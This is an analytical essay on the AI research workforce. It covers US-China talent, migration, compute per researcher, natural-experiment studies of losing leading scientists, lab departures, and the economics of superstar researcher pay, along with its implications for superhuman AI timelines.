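Companies in the United States and China build most of the leading models. Stanford HAI uses a list of notable models that Epoch AI selects by hand, for reasons such as record performance or heavy citation. It credits the United States with 50 models for 2025, China with 30 and South Korea with 5. Stanford HAI's web edition has higher counts for the United States (59) and China (35), probably because Epoch AI keeps adding models, but the ratio is almost the same. Companies on their own produced 87 of the 95 models in the printed edition, and universities produced one.

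The United States and China are closer in research papers. Of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2021, 64 had an author in the United States and 33 had one in China. For 2024, the numbers were 46 and 41. (A paper with authors in both countries counts for each.) But this is becoming a worse measure of frontier research. Companies contributed 19 of the top 100 papers of 2022 and only six of those of 2024, even as they came to dominate the building of models. China's gain is therefore mostly in published academic research, and it is hard to tell how much the labs' unpublished work would change the comparison.

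*Beyond Ethics* (2025), a paper on medical AI, cites estimates that more than half of the American AI workforce is foreign-born, and that 47% of top AI researchers took their first degree in China, compared with 18% in the United States. The exact percentages depend heavily on who counts as "top" and on the year, but they suggest that China trains a very large share of strong researchers, wherever they later work.

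Chinese labs seem to rely less on foreign-trained researchers than they once might have. *The First Compute Arms Race* (2025), a history of computer weather forecasting that draws comparisons with AI, describes DeepSeek's staff as entirely domestic, with many who never studied or did research abroad. That is probably a slight overstatement. Zegart and Johnston found that more than half of DeepSeek's authors had studied and worked only in China, so a large minority may have experience elsewhere. DeepSeek may also be unusual among Chinese labs. Alibaba, which released 11 notable models in 2025 to DeepSeek's four, could have staff with quite different backgrounds.

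### The 89% fall in migration

According to Stanford HAI, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. But the underlying data measure net flow, which is arrivals minus departures and can fall sharply while arrivals barely change. For example, if 1,000 researchers arrive in one year and 760 leave, the net gain is 240. If 900 arrive in a later year and 874 leave, the net gain is 26, which is 89% lower, although arrivals have fallen by only 10%.

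Net flow into the United States is also small. As a 12-month rolling average, it peaked at 325 people in 2022 and was 26 in 2025. These are probably monthly figures, in which case the country gained fewer than 4,000 people a year even at the peak, and about 310 in 2025, or 0.14% of the authors and inventors already there. Zeki's data leave out researchers in China, so they may also miss many moves between China and the United States, which matter most to the contest between the two countries.

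Most of the researchers who would once have moved to the United States now seem to stay where they are. India used to lose by far the most researchers of any country in the data, but its net loss has shrunk sharply. No other country has replaced the United States as a destination. The United Kingdom gained about five researchers a month in 2025, and Saudi Arabia gained about three.

The fall in migration is more likely to leave the United States short of AI researchers in the 2030s than now. Migration is roughly 3,600 people a year below its 2022 peak, and the effect would come sooner if the very best researchers made up a large share of that shortfall.

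### Does it matter where researchers work?

A researcher's move from California to Beijing doesn't change the number of researchers in the world, so it affects the total rate of progress only if it makes that person, or the colleagues on either side, more or less productive. It might do so mainly because of differences in computing power. The United States has more than ten times as many data centres as any other country, and Stanford HAI finds that notable American models have used more training compute than Chinese ones, although American labs no longer report the amounts. Chinese labs also have less money to close the gap. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the six leading Chinese AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

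Suppose that country A has 80% of the world's AI researchers and 80% of the compute, and country B has the rest. Each country's research output is proportional to the square root of the product of its number of researchers and its compute, so doubling both doubles output, but doubling only one raises it by 41%. Now suppose a quarter of A's researchers move to B, while the compute stays where it is.

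| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A's output | 80 | 69.3 | −13% |
| Country B's output | 20 | 28.3 | +41% |
| World output | 100 | 97.6 | −2.4% |

Even this enormous migration hardly changes the total, because B's gain offsets most of A's loss, but it greatly changes the balance between the countries.

The effect on when superhuman AI arrives depends on whether countries share their research. If researchers everywhere read each other's results, the date depends on the world's total research output, and a five-year wait grows by about six weeks. If each country keeps its work secret, the date depends on how fast the leading country can progress alone, and a five-year wait for country A would grow by about nine months. Today's situation is between the two. Frontier labs hide many of their methods, but DeepSeek published how it trained R1, and just knowing that OpenAI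 had succeeded with o1 helped other labs.

Other labs are also close behind the leading American ones. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity tasks performed about as well as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier. The model, whose parameters anyone can download, came from the Chinese company Z.ai. This suggests that if American labs suddenly stopped, others could catch up to where the Americans left off within a year or so, though further progress would be slower without American work to learn from.

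Where researchers work matters more to the total when some end up with almost no compute. India has the second-largest group of authors and inventors in Zeki's data, but none of the 20 organisations that Stanford HAI lists for notable models in 2025 is Indian. Frontier research loses a contributor when someone who would have joined a frontier lab in San Francisco stays in Bangalore to work on business software. The square-root example leaves this out because it assumes that everyone shares their country's compute.

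American labs also differ greatly in how much compute they have. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer*, OpenAI may have had slightly more compute than Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, while Anthropic almost certainly had much less than OpenAI. The estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents (computing power measured in terms of one widely used Nvidia chip) because its share of Google's chips is so uncertain.

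The experiments a researcher can run depend on compute per person, which has been rising even at Anthropic, the fastest-growing lab. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, or about $1.4 million per year-end employee. By the third quarter of 2026 it was spending at a rate of close to $40 billion a year, or about $7.5 million per employee. Much of this money goes to serving customers, so experiment compute per researcher has probably grown less than fivefold. Still, new hires do not seem to be leaving their colleagues with less compute for experiments.

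### How much of the work today's researchers will do

People sometimes argue that today's AI researchers will do most of the work that remains before superhuman AI. We can check this with some arithmetic.

Let N be the number of researchers today, and suppose the field grows at a continuous rate k, so that after t years it has N × e^(kt) people. Over the next T years, if nobody leaves, today's researchers will put in N × T researcher-years. The whole field, newcomers included, will put in

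N × (e^(kT) − 1) / k.

Dividing the one by the other gives the share of the work that today's researchers will do:

kT / (e^(kT) − 1).

If the field doubles every year, k is the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.69. Over two years, kT is 1.39 and e^(kT) is 4, so the share is 1.39 / (4 − 1), or 46%. The table gives the share for other growth rates, including a factor of 1.09 for AI publications and 2.7 for Anthropic's staff. On rough estimates from 2025, Google DeepMind was growing by a factor of about 1.4 a year and OpenAI was doubling.

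| Growth per year | Share over 2 years | Over 5 years | Over 10 years | When the share falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 times | 92% | 80% | 63% | After 14.6 years |
| 1.4 times | 70% | 38% | 12% | After 3.7 years |
| 2 times | 46% | 11% | 0.7% | After 1.8 years |
| 2.7 times | 32% | 3% | Under 0.1% | After 1.3 years |

The last column shows the problem with using the current generation's importance as evidence about when superhuman AI will arrive. Suppose two forecasters agree that the field grows by a factor of 1.4 each year, but one expects superhuman AI in two years and the other in ten. The first will conclude that today's researchers will do 70% of the remaining work, and the second that they will do 12%. These shares differ only because the forecasters expect different dates. At growth rates like these, saying that the current generation is decisive largely restates a short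 timeline, so it can't also be an argument for one.

If the number of researchers grows only as fast as publications, the claim is slightly more informative, because today's researchers would do most of the work even if it took 14 years. The claim is therefore easier to defend if "researchers" means everyone who writes AI papers than if it means the staff of the fastest-growing labs. For example, a university researcher who joins Anthropic next year will be new to the company but already belongs to the field's current generation.

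Both of the formula's simplifications matter. Some researchers will leave the field because they retire, get rich or lose interest. If a tenth of today's researchers leave each year and the field's overall growth rate stays the same, the current group's share over five years drops from 38% to about 30% if the field grows 40% a year, and from 11% to 9% if it doubles every year.

Training time has the opposite effect, and a larger one. If the number of researchers doubles every year and each newcomer needs a year to become useful, today's researchers do 82% of the useful work over two years and 22% over five. Without the training year, they would do 46% and 11%. Longer training therefore makes today's researchers matter more on any given timeline, but it also lengthens the timeline because less work gets done in total.

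AI agents also do some of the research work. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* describes how much work OpenAI's teams already give them, but people still set the research priorities and judge the results, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

### When newcomers are weaker than the people already there

A researcher-year is a crude unit because it counts a year of Ilya Sutskever's work the same as a year of anyone else's. If the most able people joined the field first, each new wave of researchers would add less than the one before.

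If a researcher's output is inversely proportional to the square root of their rank in the field, the 100th-best researcher produces a tenth as much as the best, and the 10,000th-best a hundredth as much. The total output of N researchers is then roughly proportional to the square root of N, so ten times as many researchers produce only about 3.2 times as much (√10). In a field of 10,000, the top 100 produce about 10% of the output.

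Now suppose that output falls in proportion to rank, so that the 100th-best person produces a hundredth as much as the best. Total output is then the sum

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N,

which grows very slowly. It is about 9.8 for 10,000 people and 12.1 for 100,000. Hiring 90,000 more researchers would raise output only about 1.2 times. The top 100 people in the original 10,000 would do 53% of the work, which is close to what people have in mind when they say that a hundred researchers drive the whole field.

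These assumptions affect both how much today's researchers matter and when superhuman AI arrives. The next table is based on a hypothetical field that has 10,000 people today and would need ten years to reach superhuman AI if it never grew. In this field, newcomers always rank below everyone already there, and nothing except growth changes the pace of the work.

| How output depends on rank | Growth per year | Today's researchers' share of output over 5 years | Time needed for the ten years' work |
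|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equal | 2 times | 11% | 3.0 years |
| Everyone equal | 1.4 times | 38% | 4.4 years |
| Falls with the square root of rank | 2 times | 37% | 4.3 years |
| Falls with the square root of rank | 1.4 times | 64% | 5.9 years |
| Falls in proportion to rank | 2 times | 85% | 7.8 years |
| Falls in proportion to rank | 1.4 times | 92% | 8.7 years |

If all researchers are equally productive, rapid hiring cuts the ten-year wait by more than half. If output falls in proportion to rank, hiring saves only one or two years, and today's researchers do nearly all of the important work. The current generation would then be decisive, even over five years, because newcomers add so little rather than because the timeline is short, and their small contribution is a reason to expect superhuman AI later.

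It would therefore be inconsistent for a forecaster to credit past breakthroughs mostly to a hundred exceptional people and then predict the next ones by extrapolating total headcount. If those hundred people do most of the work, rapid growth in the workforce should have little effect on the forecast.

Everything in the last table depends on the best people having joined first, and there is good reason to doubt that they all did. In 2005 neural networks were unfashionable and offered few jobs, so many people who would have been excellent at AI research went into physics, mathematics or finance instead. The field's later fame and salaries have given them a reason to switch. If newcomers were as able on average as the people already in the field, ten times as many researchers would produce about ten times the output, however unequal individual researchers were, because each new group would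 contain its own share of exceptional people.

Past breakthroughs also came partly from newcomers, such as the graduate students behind AlexNet and the intern among the transformer's inventors. Ranking researchers strictly by when they entered the field would have put these people near the bottom. Being young may itself help, if young researchers are more willing to drop established methods.

Frontier labs may be better than the field at picking the strongest researchers first. They can choose from hundreds of thousands of candidates, and their first few hundred hires probably included many of the strongest available at the time. Their later hires could well be weaker on average, even while the field keeps attracting talented students. For a single lab, something like the square-root rule seems a reasonable middle guess, so output would rise about threefold for each tenfold increase in research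 staff. Output probably rises somewhat faster with headcount in the whole field, where newcomers are less clearly weaker.

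## What happens to a field when its leading scientists leave, die or grow old

If the top 100 researchers in a field do half of its work, losing them could reduce its output by less than half if other people take up their projects, or by more than half if their colleagues depended on them for ideas. Economists have tried to measure both effects with natural experiments. These are events outside researchers' control, such as a sudden death or a change of government, that affect some scientists but not otherwise similar ones.

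Biographies can't separate the two effects. A biography of Geoffrey Hinton can describe his time as a carpenter before he went into AI, but not what the field would look like if he had remained a carpenter. Comparing people who work with famous scientists to people who don't is also misleading, because famous scientists tend to pick able collaborators.

In a natural experiment, researchers use people unaffected by an event to estimate what would have happened without it. Suppose fields that lost a leading scientist go from 100 papers a year to 90, while similar fields that lost nobody go from 100 to 95. The estimated effect of the loss is then five fewer papers a year rather than ten. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and most of the studies below use some version of it.

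### Deaths of leading life scientists

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, at an average age of 57. All were on a list of about 10,000 "superstars", roughly the top 5% of the profession by funding, citations, patents or honours. The 112 had each worked with an average of 47 other medical-school scientists. The economists compared these collaborators with similar collaborators of superstars who had not died.

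After the death, collaborators' output fell by 5% to 8%, with each paper weighted by how often other scientists cite its journal. The fall took three or four years to become statistically clear, and output did not recover. Across 47 collaborators, the loss equals the entire output of two to four of them, on top of whatever the dead scientist would have produced.

Collaborators who worked on the topics closest to the star's lost about 12%. Collaborators at the star's institution did no worse than those elsewhere. The loss was greater when the star's work had been heavily cited, but not when the star had unusually large grants. Azoulay and colleagues take this as circumstantial evidence that the collaborators mainly lost a source of ideas, rather than someone who could get them money or introductions.

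Collaborators are only a small part of a field, however. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) also studied everyone else. They took 452 scientists who had died, some suddenly and some after a long illness, and grouped papers by topic into small subfields. They then compared 3,076 subfields in which these scientists had been active with about 31,000 similar ones.

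In the subfields that lost a star, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers. Other scientists there published 8.6% more, and within five years this increase had offset the collaborators' decline. The decline is probably larger than in the earlier study because this one counts only papers in the star's subfield, so collaborators who switched topics appear to publish less.

The newcomers' work was also unusually good. The number of their papers among the most-cited 1% rose by 38%, while the number of little-cited ones hardly changed. Most of the newcomers had done little or nothing in the subfield before, but very few were new to science. They mostly applied ideas from outside the subfield to its usual problems, and seldom overturned the star's work.

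Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders stayed away while the star was alive because they were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. Outsiders' contributions increased most in subfields that had lost the most accomplished stars, which fits that explanation. Few of the stars could have blocked rivals directly, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on the panels that award US government health research grants, and only three had edited journals.

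These results support the view that researchers are replaceable, but they do not show that a field is better off without its stars. Total publications, excluding the star's own, rose by about 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −1% to +11%. Scientists who moved into the subfield presumably did less work elsewhere. The subfields were also tiny, with a median of fewer than 60 papers. Replacing one specialist in a profession of 200,000 is much easier than replacing a large share of its best people.

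### Dismissals and emigration

Governments have sometimes removed many scientists at once. On 7 April 1933, Germany's new Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, including university professors. In *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013) find that German and Austrian universities had dismissed 93 chemists by 1941, about 17% of all chemists teaching there.

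Fabian Waldinger, one of these economists, has also studied the scientists who stayed. *Peer effects in science* (2011) covers physics, chemistry and mathematics at German universities from 1925 to 1938. He found no sign that scientists became less productive after losing even very good colleagues in their own department.

Students suffered more from the expulsions, which damaged the next generation of mathematicians as well as the current one. *Quality matters* (Waldinger, 2010) found that doctoral students were 13 percentage points more likely to publish their dissertation in a top journal if the quality of their mathematics faculty was one standard deviation higher, roughly the gap between an average department and a good one.

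Whole departments declined too. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the dismissals with Allied bombing, which destroyed university buildings and equipment. Losing 10% of its scientific staff lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the effect persisted. Losing 10% of its facilities lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, and departments recovered. After the dismissals, the remaining professors carried on much as before. According to Moser and colleagues, departments that had dismissed people did worse for so long because they hired weaker replacements.

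Many of the dismissed scientists also continued their work in other countries. Moser and colleagues traced 26 of the chemists to the United States. They found that after 1933, patenting by American inventors grew 31% more in the 60 fields where these émigrés had patents than in the 106 fields where only other German chemists did.

The émigrés might have gone into fields that were about to grow anyway. The economists therefore made a second estimate, based on the fields in which the dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, when none of them could have chosen a topic with emigration in mind. This gave a much larger increase of 71%, but the estimate fell considerably when they allowed for existing trends in each field. The 26 people probably didn't cause all of the increase, either, because younger refugee chemists who were not yet professors worked in the same fields.

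American inventors already in these fields did not become more productive. The growth came from people who had moved into them, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 fields before. So the arrival of a prominent chemist attracted newcomers, whereas in the life sciences the death of a prominent scientist did.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, some 1,050 of its roughly 12,200 active mathematicians emigrated, including 336 who went to the United States. Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), used the fact that the two countries had specialised in different branches of mathematics. Soviet mathematicians wrote more papers than Americans on integral equations, for example, but hardly any on statistics. The arrivals therefore brought new ideas and competition to some American mathematicians and made little difference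 to others.

The competition had the larger effect. Borjas and Doran's estimates imply that an American mathematician whose earlier work perfectly matched the Soviet specialities published about 2.2 fewer papers between 1992 and 2008 than one whose work was unrelated to them. That is about a third of the 6.8 papers the average American mathematician published in that time. These Americans also produced fewer outstanding papers, and some moved to weaker universities or stopped publishing. The émigrés' own papers roughly made up for the shortfall, but there was no sign that American mathematics as a whole had grown much.

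Borjas and Doran then looked at the mathematicians who had stayed in the former Soviet Union. *Which Peers Matter?* (2015) found that if an extra 10% of the people working on a mathematician's topics emigrated, that mathematician published about 7% more papers a year. Losing colleagues at the same university or ordinary co-authors had no consistent effect. But mathematicians with the best co-authors (the top 5%) published 8% less for every 10% of their co-authors who left.

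### Why the studies disagree

The studies partly disagree because they measured different people. When an exceptional scientist leaves or dies, close collaborators lose a great deal, colleagues in the same department lose little or nothing, and rivals can gain. Doctoral students lose their teacher, but the effect on research takes years to appear.

Resources also matter. Borjas and Doran set out a simple model of this in their study of the mathematicians who stayed behind. If the number of researchers changes by *m* per cent while jobs and equipment stay the same, the productivity of each remaining researcher changes by about

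(φ − s) × m per cent.

Here φ measures how much researchers benefit from each other's ideas, and s is the share of output that comes from jobs, equipment and other resources. If φ is 0.2 and s is 0.4, when 10% of researchers leave, those who remain become about 2% more productive because each has more resources. If universities later cut their posts and equipment by 10% to match, the remaining researchers end up φ × m, or 2%, less productive than at the start.

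Limits on jobs and journal space probably explain much of the contrast between the émigré chemists and the Soviet mathematicians. American universities had few spare jobs in the early 1990s, and 12% of new mathematics PhDs were unemployed in 1991. Journals also had limited space, so the number of papers could have stayed flat even if mathematicians were learning much more than before. Patent offices have no such limit, and inventors in industry did not have to compete for a fixed number of university posts.

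None of these studies measures how losing leading scientists affects a field's total worldwide output, which is what a forecaster would most like to know. The subfield study comes closest, and it suggests that a small field can replace a single leading scientist within about five years. The German evidence suggests that an institution may struggle for much longer if it loses many people at once and can't attract equally good replacements.

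### Age and discovery

Everyone now leading AI research will eventually retire, so it matters whether important discoveries come from the young. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, collected the ages at which Nobel Prize winners and great inventors did their most famous work. NBER's *Great Inventions Come Later in Life* reports that about four-fifths of these achievements came between the ages of 27 and 50. Only 7% came at or before 26, with none before 19, and 14% came after 50.

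The average age at which people make great inventions rose by five or six years over the twentieth century. In Kellogg School of Management's *Age and great invention* (2011), Jones attributes this to the growth of knowledge, since newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute. The age at which scientists finish their doctorates rose proportionally, as we would expect if longer training caused the delay.

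This trend is too slow to have much effect on an AI timeline. At six years per century, the typical age of discovery would rise by about seven months over the next decade. AI may not follow the trend, because a new paradigm can make older knowledge less necessary. A student who took up deep learning in 2012 did not need to master the hand-written rules that much earlier AI relied on. Krizhevsky and Sutskever had relatively little to catch up on when they built AlexNet as students, although their professor was 64.

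The age at which scientists do their best work may depend more on the kind of work than on the year in which they do it. City AM's *You're probably too old to become a Nobel Prize winner* describes a 2007 study which found that "conceptual" innovators did their best work at around 25, soon after they first encountered their field's accepted ideas. "Experimental" innovators, who build up knowledge gradually, peaked in their mid-50s. AI needs both kinds, because someone with a fresh view might think of a replacement for the transformer, but it can take long experience to tell from a small test whether a method will still work in a very large model.

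People have long argued that only newcomers overturn a paradigm. The German physicist Max Planck thought that new scientific truths win because their opponents die and a younger generation grows up with the new ideas. Hinton said something similar about his own field in 2017, when he told the news site Axios that the future depended on "some graduate student who is deeply suspicious of everything I have said." He particularly doubted backpropagation.

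So far, progress in AI has not depended on a graduate student who is deeply suspicious of everything Hinton has said. Labs still train their leading models with backpropagation, and the large gains since 2017 have come from people who accepted most of his ideas. Azoulay and colleagues note that studies have also found little support for the idea, implied by Planck's claim, that older scientists are slower to accept a new paradigm.

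In "Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?", the scientists who moved into a subfield after its star researcher died were new to the subject but already experienced elsewhere. If AI is missing an idea that its present researchers are unlikely to have, the idea could come from a 35-year-old physicist who changes field next year. A forecaster would then add perhaps two or three years for that person to learn the subject, rather than the decade or more that someone now at school would need.

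### Departures from AI labs

Senior researchers often leave AI labs, so we can see how the labs do without them. Around the end of 2020, Dario Amodei, Tom Brown and several of their coauthors on the GPT-3 paper left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. OpenAI still released ChatGPT about two years later, and GPT-4 four months after that.

OpenAI lost another group in 2024. Sutskever, its chief scientist, left in May, and John Schulman, a co-founder who had worked on learning from human feedback, left in August. Mira Murati (chief technology officer), Bob McGrew (chief research officer) and Barret Zoph (a senior research leader) announced their departures on the same day in September. Alec Radford, who had led the first GPT papers, followed in December. During those months OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 and announced a stronger one, o3.

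Losing these people may still have hurt OpenAI. Sutskever had contributed to o1 before he left, and a lab's new models usually depend on research from a year or more earlier, so any damage would have shown up later. OpenAI relied on one base model from o1 to GPT-5, which could mean that it had lost some of its ability to train new ones or that it had found a better use for its chips.

Meta looks more like a lab that suffered from losing researchers. Fourteen of its researchers wrote the paper that introduced Llama, its family of language models, in February 2023. By May 2025, according to Business Insider, 11 had left, including two who co-founded Mistral, a French competitor. Meta's next two generations of Llama were among the best open-weight models of their time. Llama 4, released in April 2025, disappointed many developers, and Meta postponed the largest version.

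That delay of about two years resembles the slow decline among dead scientists' collaborators, but there are other explanations. Meta had changed the basic design of its models for Llama 4 and was under pressure from DeepSeek's success a few months earlier. Meta responded by hiring researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in the summer of 2025. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, left to start a company around the end of that year, though he had not been in charge of Llama.

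Thinking Machines Lab, which Murati founded in early 2025, lost one co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, to Meta that October. Zoph and another co-founder, Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026. By then the company had released Tinker, a service for adapting other organisations' open-weight models, but no large language model of its own. That leaves no earlier models to compare with later ones when judging the effect of the departures.

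These cases are much weaker evidence than the natural experiments. A proper test would compare OpenAI with a similar lab that had kept everyone, and no such lab exists. Researchers also choose when to leave. If they leave because they think a project is failing, we can learn little from its later failure about how much they mattered.

People who leave a lab usually keep working on AI. Schulman went from OpenAI to Anthropic and then to Thinking Machines Lab, and Zoph returned to OpenAI less than a year and a half after leaving. Moves between labs may even have sped up the field, since they spread knowledge that labs had kept secret, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, became a frontier lab. A departure can therefore hurt one company badly without changing when superhuman AI arrives.

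### If a hundred leading researchers stopped work

Suppose instead that the world's hundred most important AI researchers quit for good tomorrow. The natural experiments give some idea of how much this would delay progress, but AI differs from those fields in two important ways.

AI research moves faster than the life sciences, so both the damage from losing a leading scientist and the recovery would probably come sooner. In the life sciences, the effects of a leading scientist's death took so long to appear partly because many researchers depend on grants that last three to five years. An AI lab can test many ideas in days or weeks, and DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 within months.

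AI research also depends much more on expensive equipment. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields such as particle physics, where the cost of equipment concentrates the work in a few large teams. Frontier AI is now rather similar. An outsider with a good idea can't simply enter the field, because a few companies own most of the chips they would need. But those companies would keep their chips if their best people stopped working. In Borjas and Doran's formula, a large s means that the remaining researchers gain more from the resources left behind. Their extra experiment compute would offset some of the loss, as long as they had enough research taste to use it well.

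A simple calculation can put rough numbers on this. Let L be the share of the world's AI research output that disappears at first. Other people gradually make up for part of it, and a share p never comes back. The recoverable part shrinks to about 37% of its size every τ years. If superhuman AI would otherwise have taken T years, and T is a good deal longer than τ, the delay is about

(pT + (L − p)τ) / (1 − p).

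The table applies this to a five-year wait.

| Assumption | Lost at first (L) | Lost for good (p) | Recovery time (τ) | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers are easy to replace | 10% | 2% | 1 year | 2 months |
| In between | 30% | 10% | 1.5 years | 11 months |
| A few people matter enormously | 53% | 20% | 2 years | 25 months |

The initial losses in the first and last rows are what the top 100 of 10,000 researchers would produce under the two earlier rules for how output falls with rank. The other numbers are guesses. The recovery times are shorter than the five years in the life sciences because AI projects are shorter. The lasting losses are above zero because the departments Waldinger studied did not recover, and because close collaborators of the very best researchers seem to lose something that nobody replaces.

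The middle row seems the most reasonable, so the best guess is a delay of a little under a year, with an 80% range of about two months to three years. The upper end is higher than anything in the table because the calculation treats research as a steady flow of work. Superhuman AI may instead depend on one missing idea, and the delay could be longer if the people most likely to have it are all among the hundred. Multiple discovery protects the field much less if the leading people at every lab stop at the same time than if a single team drops out.

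For the same reason, the delay would depend on where the hundred worked. If they all came from one company, its competitors would continue at full speed, and the delay would probably be a few months at most. With only two years of work left, the middle assumptions give a delay of about six months, because the lasting loss would have less time to add up. These figures assume that only people can replace the missing researchers. If AI systems could do part of their work, the delay would be shorter.

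## What pay and investment reveal about exceptional researchers

AI companies pay some researchers far more than others, which seems to support the idea that a few people matter enormously. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates annual pay at about $50,000 for a postdoc (a researcher in a temporary university job after a doctorate), about $1 million for most researchers at frontier labs, and over $30 million for the best paid. If pay were proportional to ability, one of the best-paid researchers would be worth about 30 ordinary frontier-lab researchers, or 600 postdocs.

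### What the labs pay

Anthropic's staff costs averaged $106,920 per employee per month in the third quarter of 2026 (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). That is nearly $1.3 million a year, averaged over salespeople as well as researchers. According to the French report *Anthropic déclare des dépenses de personnel de 1,7 milliard de dollars*, about $1.1 billion of the $1.7 billion total was the accounting value of shares. Employees therefore could not spend most of it.

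The true average is probably much higher. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* notes that Anthropic could not count one large class of share awards as an expense until it went public. The French report puts the cost of those awards at $8.2 billion on the day of the listing and another $24.1 billion over roughly the next two years. The $24.1 billion alone comes to more than $2 million a year for each current employee.

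OpenAI's British subsidiary had similar costs in 2025, when its 110 employees cost about £2.3 million each, including an average salary of £794,000, according to its accounts (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). The average package roughly doubled in a year, from $1.47 million to $3.1 million (Infobae, 2026, *cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido*).

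Individual pay varies widely around these averages. American visa filings list base salaries for Anthropic's technical staff from about $134,000 to $1.38 million, excluding shares, according to Finance.ua's *Які зарплати отримують ІТ-фахівці, які працюють в Anthropic*. Infobae reports that pay for the industry's most senior researchers has risen 50% since 2022 and sometimes exceeds $10 million a year.

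The most famous offers came from Meta in the summer of 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta was offering his staff bonuses of $100 million and that nobody had yet accepted. The Chinese commentator 宁明亮Seerning (2026) reports in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* that Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed the offers and called them cheap compared with the value at stake. The same article reports that a Meta spokesman denied anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of payment.

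Kabir mentions an even larger package, reportedly worth more than $1 billion, for a researcher who left Meta in September 2026 after only a year. High pay has not obviously enlarged Meta's research staff either. 宁明亮Seerning cites one data firm's count that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785.

There are good reasons to doubt that pay measures ability. A postdoc who joins a frontier lab may earn twenty times as much the next month without being any better at research. The 2025 pay rise for OpenAI's British staff presumably did not reflect a doubling of their ability. At Anthropic, pay depends heavily on when people joined. International Business Times UK reports that employees held options to buy shares at an average price of $2.89, shortly after the company had arranged for some shareholders to sell at $25.91. Someone equally talented who joined after the price had risen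 would have made much less. *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) reports that the founders have almost equal stakes because of a policy of pay parity, though they probably did not all contribute equally.

### The superstar effect

In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen explained how small differences in ability can produce enormous differences in pay. This "superstar effect" requires that one person's work can reach a large market and that quantity can't easily make up for quality.

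Popular music meets both conditions. A recording can reach a billion listeners about as easily as a thousand, and two dull songs don't replace a good one. Epoch AI estimates that Taylor Swift earned $60–70 million from Spotify in 2025, while Ed Sheeran, Lana Del Rey and two other very popular acts each earned $5–25 million. Few people would say Swift sings several times better than Sheeran. A truck driver, by contrast, can only drive one truck at a time, and American drivers at the 90th percentile of pay earn 1.4 times the median, compared with 4.2 times for actors.

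Epoch AI argues that AI research also meets both conditions. The market is large, because a frontier lab serves the same few models to hundreds of millions of people. Suppose a lab spends $40 billion a year on compute, about as much as Anthropic does. One researcher finds a method that cuts the bill by 1%, and another finds one that cuts it by 1.1%. The second method is only a tenth better, but it saves the lab an extra $40 million a year. At a company that spends $4 million a year on compute, the same difference would save $4,000.

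The lab would not pay $40 million for that difference if it could get the same saving by hiring two ordinary researchers. Epoch AI thinks it often can't, because experiment compute is scarce. Suppose a lab can run only ten large experiments at a time. A star researcher gets insights from three of them, and a "merely very good" one gets insights from two. Hiring more very good researchers does not help much, because they get the same two insights.

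Suppose each insight in the example is worth $30 million to the lab, and very good researchers earn $1 million. Replacing one of them with the star brings in a third insight, so the lab would gain by paying the star any amount less than $31 million. If rival labs bid the star's pay up to that limit, the star earns 31 times as much as a very good researcher for 1.5 times as many insights. The very good researcher's two insights are worth $60 million, but the lab doesn't have to pay close to that because plenty of other people could supply the same two.

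This depends heavily on assuming that very good researchers all have the same insights. If each instead had an independent 20% chance of learning something from each experiment, two of them would together get 3.6 insights on average, and five would get 6.7. The lab could then beat the star cheaply. It breaks even when half of the second researcher's insights are new, since the two then get three insights between them.

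Researchers' insights probably overlap a lot, but not completely. Multiple discovery is common for important ideas in AI, which suggests that able people often see the same things. But Hinton at first told Rumelhart why backpropagation wouldn't work, so even two excellent researchers can draw opposite conclusions about the same idea. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that talent density matters more than the number of people, but it has kept hiring very fast.

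Because of the superstar effect, a small gap in ability can produce a hundredfold pay gap, but the gap in ability may also be large. Epoch AI itself points out that research may need several skills that multiply together, such as inventing algorithms, writing reliable code and coordinating thousands of chips. Someone twice as good as their colleagues at four such skills would be 16 times as productive. We cannot tell from pay alone whether the best researchers are 1.5 times or 16 times as good as the rest.

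### Other reasons for high pay

Labs pay senior researchers partly for information. These researchers know the unpublished results of their employer's expensive experiments, including the failures. A recruit who can warn a new employer against a $50 million training run may be worth tens of millions of dollars, even if the recruit never has another good idea. This knowledge helps a lab that is behind catch up, but it does little to make superhuman AI arrive sooner.

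Many of the best-paid researchers also manage teams. A manager who makes fifty people 10% more productive adds the equivalent of five people. Good management contributes to progress, but it is different from having rare insights, and other organisations routinely train people to manage well.

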